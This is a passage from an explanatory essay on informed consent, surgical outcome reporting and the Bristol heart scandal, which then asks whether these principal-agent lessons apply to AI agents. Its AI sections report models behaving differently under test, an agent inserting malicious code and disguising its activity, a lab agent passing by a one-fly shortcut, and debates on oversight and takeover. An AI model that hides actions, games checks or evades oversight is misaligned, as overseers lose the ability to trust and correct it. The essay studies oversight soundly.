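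Patients may also rate doctors more highly for encouraging them. Among the lung cancer patients, 74 per cent of those who gave their doctors a perfect score for communication were wrong about their chance of a cure, against 61 per cent of those who gave scores below 80 out of 100. For bowel cancer the figures were 85 and 72 per cent. Hopeful patients may simply have rated everything more generously. But if optimistic talk raises the scores, paying doctors according to patient ratings gives them a reason to mislead patients.

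A patient who says "I don't want the numbers, do what you think best" knows that she lacks information and has chosen to rely on the doctor, as a parliament leaves interest rates to a central bank. A patient who wrongly believes that chemotherapy will probably cure her has made no such choice. Surveys that count both as uninformed hide this difference, and few researchers have asked patients how much they wanted to know.

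### What a patient needs in order to refuse

Knowing a treatment's purpose seldom gives patients grounds to refuse it, because the purpose is nearly always a reason to accept. Almost all of the women in the Ethiopian hospital knew why they needed surgery, but nearly half did not know the possible complications, so they could not have refused because of them.

Knowing the odds matters more, though a rough idea may be enough. Suppose a patient values a cure at 100, puts the burden of chemotherapy at 8, and wrongly believes that chemotherapy has a 10 per cent chance of curing her. That chance is worth 10 to her. Her decision also depends on how much she values the extra months the treatment is likely to bring.

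| Value of the extra months | If she believes in a 10% chance of a cure | If she knows there is no chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 + 5 − 8 = 7, accepts | 5 − 8 = −3, refuses |
| 12 | 10 + 12 − 8 = 14, accepts | 12 − 8 = 4, accepts |

The mistake changes the decision only for a patient who places little value on the extra months. To avoid it, she needs to know only that the chance of a cure is below 3 per cent, the point at which the treatment stops being worth its burden to her. She does not need an exact figure or any knowledge of how the drugs work.

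Patients do seem to care whether a treatment can cure them. Weeks and colleagues cite earlier surveys in which people with advanced cancer said they would accept a toxic treatment for a 1 per cent chance of a cure, but would refuse it for a substantially longer life without one. Many of the patients who wrongly expected a cure may therefore have accepted chemotherapy they would otherwise have refused. The study cannot show how many, because nobody asked them what they would have done if they had known.

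A patient must also be able to weigh what she knows, at least enough to apply it to herself. She may accept that chemotherapy does not cure people with her disease and still assume that she will be the exception. In the MacArthur competence test, one of the interviews that Faisal and colleagues reviewed, the interviewer checks separately whether the patient can repeat the facts, whether she believes they apply to her, and whether she can reason from them to a choice. But she does not have to weigh her options well to refuse treatment, because the law lets her refuse for a bad reason.

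A patient also has to know that she may refuse, and what will happen to her if she does. A quarter of trial participants did not know that they could withdraw. A larger share did not know that other treatment was available, so they did not know what would happen if they refused.

The facts that patients miss are not very difficult to understand. "This will ease your chest pain but will not prevent a heart attack" is a simple sentence, and so is "a computer will choose your treatment at random". Difficulty understanding therefore explains less of the failure than one might infer from the scores. In many cases the patient never heard the fact, forgot it or could not bring herself to believe it.

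It is harder to know which simple fact a particular patient needs. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* gives the example of a professional violinist who joins a trial of a drug that can damage the nerves in the fingertips. Another patient might forget that risk and still make the same decision, but for the violinist it could outweigh everything else on the form. They will recognize its importance only if the doctor mentions the nerve damage or the patient mentions playing the violin.

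## Raising patients' understanding, and protections that do not depend on it

Most of the facts that patients miss are simple, so a better explanation ought to help. In many randomised trials, patients given new explanations generally learned more than those given the usual ones, but the gains were mostly modest. A patient who still understands little depends on other people to check the doctor's work, and at a children's heart unit in Bristol in the early 1990s nobody did so effectively.

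### Longer talks, plainer forms and repeating back

In 2004 James Flory and Ezekiel Emanuel reviewed 42 trials of ways to explain medical research to the people joining it. Videos and computer presentations made no significant difference in 9 of 12 trials. Rewritten consent forms helped in 6 of 15, but five of those six trials were of limited quality. Longer conversations did best, improving understanding significantly in three of five trials and falling just short of significance in the other two. Five trials are not many, but conversation has the advantage over a form that participants can ask questions and get answers.

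Emanuel has since found that redesigning a consent form can improve understanding. In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (2026), Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues gave 334 American adults one of three forms describing the same stroke-prevention study. The original, which a drug company had used with real patients, was 21 pages long and suited a reader of about 16. The other two, of 14 and 3 pages, suited a reader of about 11. People who read the 14-page form answered 79.3 per cent of the questions correctly, against 65.7 per cent for the original and 69.3 per cent for the shortest. Plain wording seems to have helped, but cutting the form to three pages lost most of the benefit. The participants were not patients and had no real decision to make. At least 93 per cent of each group felt well informed, although those who read the original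 form got about a third of the answers wrong.

Doctors can also ask patients to repeat the explanation in their own words. Fink and colleagues tested this with 575 surgical patients at seven American veterans' hospitals and reported the results in *Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back* (2010). Patients in the repeat-back group could not sign until they had explained the key points satisfactorily, according to *Patient Perceptions of Surgical Informed Consent*, a later analysis of the trial. They scored 71.4 per cent on a test afterwards, against 68.2 per cent for the other patients, which is about one more right answer in thirty. The consent process took 2.6 minutes longer with repeat-back.

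That gain is small, but teach-back has influential supporters. The Commonwealth Fund reports that the National Quality Forum, an American standards body, recommends it. Few doctors seem to use it routinely. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* cites a 2021 survey of American junior doctors in which 17 per cent routinely asked patients to explain their discharge plans.

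### Decision aids and what patients choose

A decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that explains a patient's options and the likely benefits and harms of each, and helps the patient work out which benefits and harms matter most to them. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a review from the Cochrane research network, combined 209 trials with 107,698 participants. Decision aids raised knowledge scores by about 12 points out of 100. People who used an aid were 1.94 times as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks. If 30 in 100 patients would understand the risks accurately after an ordinary consultation, about 58 would with an aid. Users were also 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that matched their values, although the evidence was less certain. Using an aid during a consultation made it a minute and a half longer.

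Decision aids can change patients' choices as well as raise their scores. The 2017 edition of the Cochrane review found that about 14 per cent fewer people chose major elective surgery after using an aid, though the true reduction could have been anywhere from zero to 25 per cent. Fewer men chose a screening test for prostate cancer, but more people with diabetes chose to start a new drug, so the aids did not simply put people off treatment. *The CORBEL matrix on informed consent in clinical studies* cites a 1998 review in which people asked to take part in research tended to consent less often when they had more information and more time to reflect.

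Better information evidently led some of these patients to refuse something they would otherwise have agreed to. Without it, their consent would have been a formality. But someone has to write a decision aid for each choice and keep it up to date, and patients rely on that person to include the right options.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, could make plain explanations much easier to produce. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) found 33 studies of the idea, but the AI helped to obtain consent in only five. In one randomised trial, patients who had help from an AI tool understood the risks of their procedure better than patients whose doctors explained everything. In another, doctors thought that men considering a vasectomy had understood more after using an AI tool, and the consultations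 were about three minutes shorter. The doctors' opinion is weak evidence, since the anaesthetists in Leipzig could not tell which of their patients had understood.

Most other researchers have assessed the consent text rather than how well patients understood it. In *Quality, readability, and information fidelity of large language model–generated versus physician-authored informed-consent*, rheumatologists in Beijing scored consent information for 70 patients without knowing whether a doctor or a model had written it. The model's versions scored higher, with a median of 60 against 50, and covered risks and alternatives better. They were also slightly harder to read, and 27.1 per cent of them contained invented information, while none of the doctors' versions did. Patients cannot tell an invented risk from a real one, so a doctor has to check every text, which takes up some of the time saved.

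*Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which models wrote or simplified surgical consent documents. None showed that patients understood more. In a Korean study of liver surgery, the model's sentences were shorter, but reviewers thought its descriptions of risk were worse.

Patients may also want more from a consultation than clear information. In *Is Consent-GPT valid?*, Koliou and colleagues showed everyone the same transcript of a conversation about gallbladder surgery. They told some people that the patient had talked to a surgeon, some to a junior doctor and others to a chatbot. Although 87.6 per cent thought consent given to the chatbot was valid, only 59.5 per cent were satisfied with it, compared with more than 93 per cent for either doctor.

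### Licences, ethics committees and second opinions

A medical licence spares patients from judging a doctor's training themselves. The General Medical Council (GMC) has kept Britain's register of doctors since 1858 and can remove a doctor who is dangerous. But a licence only sets a minimum standard, so patients cannot use it to judge whether a surgeon is good at a particular operation. Until 2012, a British doctor also normally kept it for life unless somebody complained. Doctors now have to renew it every five years, with evidence from appraisals, colleagues and patients.

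Research ethics committees review the plan for a study before researchers approach anyone, and can refuse a study whose risks are too high for what it might discover. This protects even participants who understand nothing about the study. It is hard to measure how much, because nobody knows what would have happened in the studies that committees refused or that researchers never proposed.

The committees have less influence over consent itself. Emanuel and colleagues point out that American committees assess only the written form, and that many insist on adding standard wording that nobody has tested on readers. *Interactive Informed Consent* describes a 1982 study in which 28 per cent of research patients at veterans' hospitals did not know that they were research subjects, although every patient in the study had a signed form on file.

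A second opinion can protect a patient from an unnecessary procedure, especially if the second doctor earns nothing from it. In 1992 the cardiologist Thomas Graboys and colleagues reported on 168 patients whose doctors had recommended an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, often the first step towards a stent or bypass surgery. Graboys's team judged that 80 per cent did not need it. Over the next four years, about 1 per cent of the patients died of heart disease each year, a low rate. These patients had chosen to seek another opinion, so they may not have been typical. Patients who trust their first doctor may never think to ask for one. A second doctor who agrees that a child needs an operation may also not know how often the surgeon's patients die.

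### Children's heart surgery in Bristol

In 1984 the British government made Bristol one of nine centres for heart surgery on babies. Two surgeons, James Wisheart and Janardan Dhasmana, performed open-heart operations at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, where they also operated on adults. The children's heart specialists worked in another hospital. The unit never treated as many babies as the planners thought a centre needed for good results.

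The anaesthetist Stephen Bolsin joined the infirmary in 1988 and noticed that operations took longer than at his previous hospital in London. The unit's own figures also showed poor results. The BRI Inquiry's *Final Report* (2001), the report of the public inquiry into the unit, gives these death rates after open-heart surgery on children under one.

| Period | Bristol | Nearest UK figure |
|---|---|---|
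| 1984–87 | 27% | 22% |
| 1988 | 37.9% | 22% |
| 1989–90 (annual report) | 37.5% | 18.8% |
| 1990 (calendar year) | 12.8% | 15.8% |
| 1991 | 30% | 15.8% |

The units did so few operations that any one year's results were easy to explain away. Suppose a unit operates on 30 babies in a year and 12 die, when the national rate would predict six. An average unit would have a year that bad by chance about once in a century, so with nine units in the country, it would happen to one of them about every 12 years. But if 36 of 90 babies die over three years, the chance of an average unit having results that bad is about 1 in 90,000. The Bristol surgeons did add up several years' results, which were consistently poor, but Wisheart maintained that their patients were sicker than those at other units.

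In August 1990 Bolsin told the chief executive, John Roylance, in a letter that the unit's death rate for babies was among the highest in the country. Roylance thought the letter was about something else. Bolsin says Wisheart then rebuked him at a meeting for telling outsiders, but Wisheart denied that the meeting took place. In 1991 Bolsin recorded in minutes that deaths were thought to be reaching "crisis proportions", and a colleague told him not to produce minutes again. Bolsin also says a senior anaesthetist advised him to "keep his head down".

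Bolsin and Andrew Black, another anaesthetist, collected the results of 233 children's operations from 1991 and 1992. Bolsin showed them to professors, managers and eventually a government official, but not to the two surgeons, because he feared losing access to the data. He had misclassified four deaths, which made his work easier to dismiss. The BRI Inquiry judged the data broadly accurate, but regretted that he had not approached Dhasmana, who was willing to admit to shortcomings.

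Wisheart was harder to challenge because he was the hospital trust's medical director and worked closely with Roylance. In April 1994 a colleague took Wisheart, Bolsin and a professor of cardiac surgery to dinner to discuss any concerns, but neither Bolsin nor the professor raised any. Three days later Wisheart told the trust's board that the unit was getting excellent results with children. That July, Bolsin gave his data to Peter Doyle, a doctor at the Department of Health. Doyle put it in a filing cabinet without reading it, although he wrote to the hospital for reassurance.

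Each outside body assumed that another was checking the unit's results. The Royal College of Surgeons inspected the infirmary twice as a place to train surgeons. Both inspection teams seem to have believed that the operating theatre and intensive care were on the same floor. In fact, staff moved children between them in a cramped lift that had no emergency equipment and that anyone could stop by pressing a button.

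By then Dhasmana had stopped performing the arterial switch on newborns. The operation reconnects the heart's two main arteries the right way round. He still performed it on older children, and planned to operate on Joshua Loveday, aged 18 months, on 12 January 1995. A professor of surgery urged Wisheart to stop the operation. The evening before, nine doctors met and agreed there was no clinical reason not to proceed, though Bolsin opposed the operation on other grounds. Wisheart knew that Roylance was considering an outside review but did not tell the meeting. Joshua died on the operating table.

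The hospital then called in outside reviewers and largely stopped the operations until a new surgeon arrived in May. Bolsin had moved to Australia by 1998, when the GMC found Wisheart, Dhasmana and Roylance, who was also a doctor, guilty of serious professional misconduct. It struck off Wisheart and Roylance and barred Dhasmana from operating on children for three years.

The Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry estimated that between 30 and 35 more children under one died after open-heart surgery in Bristol from 1991 to 1995 than would have died at a typical English unit. The death rate was probably double the national rate, and the difference was not due to Bristol treating sicker patients. The estimate is statistical, so nobody can say which children would have lived elsewhere.

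### What the parents had agreed to

Parents in Bristol signed consent forms without seeing any of these comparisons. In routine cases, junior doctors traditionally collected the signatures as part of admitting the child. Some parents felt staff had explained the surgery well, while others remembered being shown a diagram on a paper towel. A surgeon might quote an 80 per cent chance of success without making clear whether the figure was his own, the unit's or the country's. The BRI Inquiry thought this was probably no worse than practice elsewhere, because most doctors then believed in protecting parents from too much information.

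Parents could have seen the importance of a death rate twice the national one without understanding heart surgery, but the unit had that information and they did not. Bolsin understood the work well enough to recognise the problem, but he worked alongside the people he was criticising and had no authority over them. In the deterrence inequality, *d* was reasonably high for anyone who looked at several years together, but the penalty *F* was zero for a long time.

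Bristol's results improved quickly once the hospital had a new surgeon and had moved the operations to the children's hospital, changes that did not require parents to understand any more than before. Paul Aylin and colleagues calculated in 2004 that the death rate after open-heart surgery on babies there fell from 29 per cent in 1991–95 to 3 per cent in 1999–2002, while the rate for England fell from 12 to 4 per cent.

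### How surgeons' results became public

The BRI Inquiry recommended that patients should be able to see how hospitals and surgical teams perform. Under political pressure, heart surgeons were the first to report their performance. *Factors which influence the cardiac surgeon's decision not to operate on patients* recounts that their professional society published a list in 2003 that named every consultant but gave no death rates. The list recorded only whether each surgeon met the standard of being within the 99.99 per cent confidence interval around the national average.

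That was a very lenient standard. With a national death rate of 2 per cent, a surgeon who performed 200 bypass operations would expect about four deaths, but could have had nearly three times as many and still met the standard. In 2005 the *Guardian* used the new Freedom of Information Act to get surgeons' actual death rates from hospitals, and printed them. The health service extended publication to other specialties in 2013. Hospitals in England and Wales must now report every children's heart operation, and outsiders validate the data each year, according to *Risk Models for Monitoring Postoperative Complication Rates After Paediatric Cardiac Surgery*.

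### New York's report cards

New York State had started much earlier. Its health department began collecting data on every bypass operation in 1989 and published hospitals' death rates from 1990. The newspaper *Newsday* sued for the surgeons' figures and got them in 1991.

The state adjusted the rates so that hospitals with sicker patients would not look worse. From each patient's age and illnesses, statisticians calculated how many deaths to expect, then worked out

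adjusted rate = (actual deaths ÷ expected deaths) × state average

If a hospital had 15 deaths when its patients' condition predicted 20, and the state average was 3 per cent, its adjusted rate was 2.25 per cent.

Edward Hannan and colleagues reported in 1994 that New York's adjusted death rate fell by 41 per cent in three years, from 4.17 per cent in 1989 to 2.45 per cent in 1992. The unadjusted rate fell by only 21 per cent. Patients may have been getting sicker, but hospitals had also begun to record many more of their illnesses, which raises the expected number of deaths and so lowers the adjusted rate. Deaths fell by a similar proportion in Massachusetts, which published no such figures. However, Eric Peterson and colleagues found that the unadjusted rate among elderly patients fell by 33 per cent in New York between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19 per cent in the country as a whole.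 Publishing the figures probably reduced deaths, but by much less than 41 per cent.

A surgeon can also improve a published death rate by refusing the patients most likely to die. Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients have a 1 per cent risk of dying in surgery. The other 200 have a 10 per cent risk with surgery and a 20 per cent risk without it.

| | Surgeons accept everyone | Surgeons refuse the 200 sickest |
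|---|---|---|
| Deaths after surgery | 28 of 1,000 | 8 of 800 |
| Published death rate, unadjusted | 2.8% | 1% |
| Deaths among patients refused | none refused | 40 of 200 |
| All deaths | 28 | 48 |

Perfectly adjusting results for how sick patients were would remove the temptation to turn away the sickest, but only if surgeons trusted the adjustment. In a 1996 survey in Pennsylvania, which also published results, 63 per cent of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on the sickest patients.

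David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite looked for this effect in *Is More Information Better?* (2003). They followed all elderly heart-attack patients, whether or not they had surgery, so that the data would include those whom surgeons turned away. After New York and Pennsylvania began publishing, bypass surgery there shifted towards healthier patients, compared with other states. Sicker patients had worse outcomes and cost more to treat. The researchers concluded that publication had done more harm than good, at least in its first few years.

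Their method is better than counting deaths after surgery, but it depends on other states being a fair comparison. Later evidence from England was more encouraging. Ben Bridgewater and colleagues studied 25,730 bypass patients in the north-west over eight years and found that the death rate fell from 2.4 to 1.8 per cent, with no sign that surgeons were avoiding high-risk cases.

### Who used the figures

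Few patients used published ratings to choose a surgeon or hospital. Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein asked 474 heart surgery patients in Pennsylvania about the state's guide. Only 12 per cent had known of it before their operation, and fewer than 1 per cent both knew their surgeon's or hospital's rating and said that it had mattered much to their choice. In New York, Ashish Jha and Epstein found in 2006 that hospitals neither gained patients after good ratings nor lost them after bad ones, even though patients at the best-rated hospitals were about half as likely to die as those at the worst-rated.

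Hospitals paid more attention to the state's data. St Peter's Hospital in Albany learned from it that its problem was with emergency patients, 26 per cent of whom died in 1992. The hospital began to stabilise them before surgery, and in 1993 none of its 54 emergency patients died. Twenty-seven New York surgeons who did few bypass operations stopped doing them between 1989 and 1992. Their average adjusted death rate had been 11.9 per cent, almost four times the state average.

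Hospitals can learn from their figures without publishing them. In northern New England, surgeons shared their results privately and visited one another's hospitals, and deaths fell by about a quarter. But those surgeons wanted to compare their results. Wisheart and Roylance also had the figures, and publishing them would have made them much harder to ignore, even if no parent had read them.

### What the signature adds

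If licensing and published results work, a patient's signature no longer has to serve as a check on the surgeon, which it never did well. A Bristol parent's signature did not make the operation any safer, and nearly all the women at the Ethiopian hospital signed a form they had not read.

The patient still has to decide whether the treatment is worth it. Suppose two people have equally bad knees and the same excellent surgeon. One wants to go walking in the mountains again. The other looks after a disabled husband and cannot spend six weeks recovering. A regulator can make sure both would get a competent operation, but cannot know that the second should probably wait.

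The signature requirement also makes the surgeon see the patient before operating, when the patient can still refuse. This can help even a patient who remembers little of the explanation, provided the surgeon mentions the facts most likely to change the decision. In Bristol, one of those facts was the unit's death rate, and parents who knew it could have asked for a referral to another hospital.

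## Whether the human cases apply to AI systems

AI companies now sell agents, systems that take a goal in plain language, plan the steps and carry them out through other software. Whoever sets the goal is a principal who often cannot follow the work. But spies, central bankers, traders and surgeons are human, and researchers disagree about how much people who delegate to machines can learn from their history.

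### Are cleverer agents harder to control?

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2019) argued that research on agency gives no reason to expect catastrophe merely because agents are cleverer than their principals. Hanson was answering the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who feared that people would hand more and more decisions to systems that pursue easily measured goals, such as company profits, and eventually lose the ability to steer society.

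When a principal cannot fully see an agent's work, the agent can often keep more than the principal would otherwise have to pay. Economists call the extra an agency rent. Hanson expected such rents to grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. If an agent who creates 100 keeps 10, one who creates 200 would keep 20, and the principal's share would rise from 90 to 180. Economists have found that agency problems get worse when agents can hide more of what they do, when results are noisier, and when agents are hard to replace or can easily coordinate. They have not found that the problems get worse when agents are more intelligent, and they typically model agents as perfect reasoners.

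Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old monarch choosing ministers, and doubts that the child would do worse with more capable ones. History has examples on both sides. Cardinal Mazarin governed France for the young Louis XIV, made himself very rich and left the king a stronger monarchy. Edward V of England was 12 when he inherited the crown in April 1483, and his uncle and protector, Richard, had taken it by the end of June. Richard had arrested or killed the men most likely to stop him, and he was not obviously cleverer than Mazarin. A child ruler depends on other adults who can see what a minister is doing and have the power to intervene.

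Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson replied to Hanson in 2020 that the economists' models provide little evidence either way. Christiano told them he did not expect unusually large rents. He thought the danger would come later, when AI systems used their accumulated rents to gain influence. Agency models estimate the size of a rent but leave out what the agent does with it. If agents save the 10 they keep out of every 100 while people spend the other 90, the agents eventually own nearly all the savings, even though people's incomes never fall.

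Other writers fear accidents, in which a system does something its owners never thought of. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine asked to stop the oceans turning acidic. It invents a catalyst that works, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air. Most agency models rule out such surprises by assuming that the principal knows every action open to the agent. Carlier and Davidson searched the literature, consulted specialists and found only two papers in which the principal reasoned less well than the agent. They did not expect much from new models of accidents either, because a modeller would have to assume that the agent has a disastrous option the principal does not know about, and the disaster would follow directly from that assumption.

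Hanson puts the burden of argument on those who think AI is radically different. The historical cases are more helpful than the models because human principals are often unaware of what they have authorised. Several of AIG's top executives learned of the collateral clause in the company's own contracts only when Goldman Sachs invoked it, and UBS's board did not know how much an AAA tranche could lose. In both cases, though, somebody understood the danger and could have explained it. History offers much less guidance on an agent whose work nobody can explain.

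### Asymmetric understanding

Markus Brunnermeier, an economist at Princeton, considers that possibility in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), a paper he wrote for the August 2026 meeting of central bankers at Jackson Hole.

Under asymmetric information, one side knows more, but both use the same concepts. Two bond traders may disagree about whether interest rates will rise, but each knows what the other means by a rise. Under asymmetric understanding, one side can reliably predict how the other will respond, while the other's best account of the first is systematically wrong. An AI system that has learned from much of what people have written might understand people in this way, while people could not understand the system. That would be a worse problem than a legislator's inability to read computer code, because a programmer could read the code for her.

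In Brunnermeier's definition, understanding is always relative to a question. A person understands something well enough if no further correct detail would change the answer by more than a tolerable error *ε*:

|*a*(*M*, *i*) − *a*(*M*′, *i*)| ≤ *ε*

Here *M* is the person's picture of the world, *M*′ is any correct but more detailed version, and *a* is the answer each yields in circumstances *i*. The condition must hold in all the circumstances the question covers. Aspirin meets this condition. It went on sale in 1899, scientists explained how it worked only in 1971, and the explanation did not change how doctors prescribed it.

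A patient can take aspirin without having read the studies. Brunnermeier argues that society understands more than any of its members because people can rely on experts. This trust is justified if somebody understands each part of the subject, and if institutions can judge the experts' performance, detect lapses and impose consequences. An AI agent may not meet the first condition, since it could do things that no human fully understands. An agent may also adapt to the people who test it, whereas aspirin's effects are stable.

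Brunnermeier cites experiments in which AI models behaved differently when they had signs that they were being tested. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that agents in one evaluation took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, a model tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The project's maintainer refused the code. The model's provider had disabled some safeguards for the test, so the results do not show how often this happens in ordinary use.

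Human agents also behave better under inspection. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions when they detected an official test. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road, without reading the software.

Whether asymmetric understanding matters depends on what the principal needs to know. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that professional commentators took for a mistake. They later worked out why it was strong, and Brunnermeier accepts that the asymmetry then disappeared. But even spectators who never understood the move could see who won the game. A computer can check a proof that no mathematician has been able to absorb. A principal who can measure the result independently may not need the agent's reasons, as parliaments found with inflation. Not understanding the agent is a much more serious problem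 where results are slow to appear or easy to fake.

Brunnermeier's picture of human society is also rather flattering. Paulson & Co. understood the weakness of mortgage CDOs, but its knowledge did not reach the boards of the banks that held them. Nobody at the NSA fully understood its phone-records system until engineers mapped it, and engineers may not be able to map a highly capable AI model in the same way. Overseers might use other AI systems to interpret it. Brunnermeier suggests releasing a model to the public only if the supervisor already has a more capable one, but the supervisor would then have to trust its own model.

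Brunnermeier presents all this as an adverse scenario to prepare for, and thinks the benefits of AI in finance will probably outweigh the risks.

### Rost's six requirements

Tony Rost, who directs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, asks in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) whether people could govern an AI system to which they had given public authority. Rost imagines a system more capable than any human institution, with a limited job such as checking that countries keep to a treaty. Humans can suspend it and must regularly renew its mandate, and it at least tries to do its job.

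Rost sets six requirements, all of which the system must meet, and first tries each on an existing institution.

| Requirement | Existing institution | Result there | Superintelligent authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: citizens can assess its reasons | COMPAS, a formula that predicts reoffending | A court allowed it only as advice, with warnings | Fails; needs new political theory |
| Accountability: it must explain itself and face sanctions | Central banks | Largely met | Depends on technical progress |
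| Corrigibility: people can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators | Met while social pressure and term limits held | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination: people can contest its power | European Commission | Formal checks, but weak political contest | Fails; needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity: it does only what lower levels cannot | National parliaments' right to object to EU laws | The objections are not binding | Fails; better design might help |
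| Resilience: its failure does not bring down the rest | Financial regulation after 2008 | More layers, but weak enforcement | Fails; better design might help |

The superintelligent authority fails four of the six. Citizens could not follow its reasons or effectively contest its decisions. It would also tend to acquire new tasks by doing the old ones well, and everyone would depend on a single system. Rost thinks independent reviewers who enforce the limits of its mandate, or several AI systems that check one another, might help with the last two problems.

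COMPAS is a simple statistical model, but courts cannot inspect it because its developer claims it as a trade secret. Rost calls this opacity. Incomprehensibility is worse because people could see all the reasoning and still not be able to follow it. Rost accepts that if an AI system's reasoning proved merely opaque, its lack of legitimacy would become an engineering problem.

Rost's most useful point is that checks may fail together. If a central bank explains itself badly, parliament can still question the governor and appoint another. But if parliament cannot evaluate the bank's work at all, both its questions and its appointments are guesses. Suppose each of three checks misses one serious fault in ten. If the checks are independent, all three will miss about one fault in 1,000. If they all depend on the same understanding, all three could miss one in ten.

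Several safeguards can fail for the same reason even without superintelligence. At UBS, faith in the AAA rating undermined the risk measures, the approvals and the reports to senior managers at once. Rost thinks the six requirements work largely as independent checks on existing institutions. But Rost applies only one requirement to each institution, so the cases cannot show how all six would work in a single institution.

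Rost also argues that oversight has always relied on a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. Parliaments rely on this similarity less than Rost suggests when they oversee central banks, because they can judge the banks by the inflation rate. Rost answers that a superintelligent system could shape the figures people use to judge it. That is possible, but it is in some tension with the assumption that the system is trying to do its job.

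A sceptic might object that democratic requirements are bound to reject a system that, by definition, nobody can understand. Rost replies that the requirements give varied results for existing institutions. This shows that they can distinguish between human institutions, but not that any real AI system will be beyond human evaluation, which Rost assumes at the outset.

### Laws that require a human overseer

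Algorithms and AI systems already in use have exposed more ordinary problems. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. But *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, because it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policies: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance and ten policies on two controversial types of risk assessment. The policies dealt with human judgement in individual decisions, such as a judge deciding whether to follow an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial. Washington State, for example, requires "meaningful human review" when agencies use facial recognition in high-impact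 decisions.

Most of the research that Green reviewed suggested that people could not reliably do what the policies required. For example, they relied too heavily on the algorithm's advice. The policies could then do harm by making a faulty algorithm seem safe and letting its vendor blame the official who had approved the decision. Green drew on studies of how people use algorithms and did not measure whether places with such policies suffered less harm. Many of the algorithms were far from superhuman. Rost cites research in which COMPAS predicted reoffending no better than untrained volunteers who had very little information. Overseers can evidently fail even when people can understand the system.

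AI agents give the overseer much more to check. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes an earlier study in which five agents worked together on a question about American presidents' birthplaces. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words. A person could understand such a log but would seldom have time to read it.

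Passi and Singh also observed a biology laboratory that was testing agents on routine research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly, then averaged those across the group. Instead it used one fly to represent them all. By chance, that fly moved at about the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted error and the agent passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's procedure. This evidence comes from one laboratory, but it shows that checking results can miss a bad method that happened to work once. Repeating the task with other flies would probably have exposed the flaw.

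According to Passi and Singh, a person can intervene effectively only if they know enough about the agent, can see its work and can control what it does, so a pause button is little use to someone who cannot tell when to press it. Brunnermeier raises a similar problem with requiring human approval for large trades by AI systems. People who have to approve too many trades will stop checking them, and anyone who approves a trade that nobody can explain becomes liable for something they cannot judge.

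Green would make agencies justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that it suits the task and that people can oversee it as planned. The public would then have to review and approve the plan. This moves the decision to a stage when people have time to gather evidence, but the public would still need someone to check what the agency had written.

The biologists knew enough about fruit flies to recognise a bad shortcut, and anyone could have read the 7,230 words in an afternoon. The human cases are a fairly good guide to the agents in these studies. They would be a much poorer guide to an agent whose methods no expert could assess and whose results nobody could measure independently.

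### Who informs the auditors

On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

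The White House published the first deadlines on 3 December. By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

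None of these commitments specifies what the auditors may inspect, who will read their findings or what happens if the findings are bad. An auditor could be useful to a company's directors, especially if the independent committee chose it and it reported directly to the directors. But the government and the public would be relying on a firm that the company had hired. Banks likewise paid the agencies that rated their CDOs.

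Even an auditor who is independent of the company may depend on the AI model for information. Passi and Singh warn that a model's account of its own reasoning can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. An auditor who relied on such accounts would repeat the mistake Credit Suisse made when it put the regulator's questions to Lex Greensill and passed on his answers. Auditors could avoid this by running their own tests and examining random samples of what the model does in ordinary use, when it is less likely to behave as if someone were testing it.

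Passi and Singh advise organisations that adopt AI agents to insist on access to logs and the right to an independent assessment, rather than rely on the vendor's goodwill. A customer can refuse to buy without those rights, but a government relying on voluntary pledges has no such power. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. The board could give the government its own source of information if it had the right to inspect the models and had members or staff who knew how to do so.
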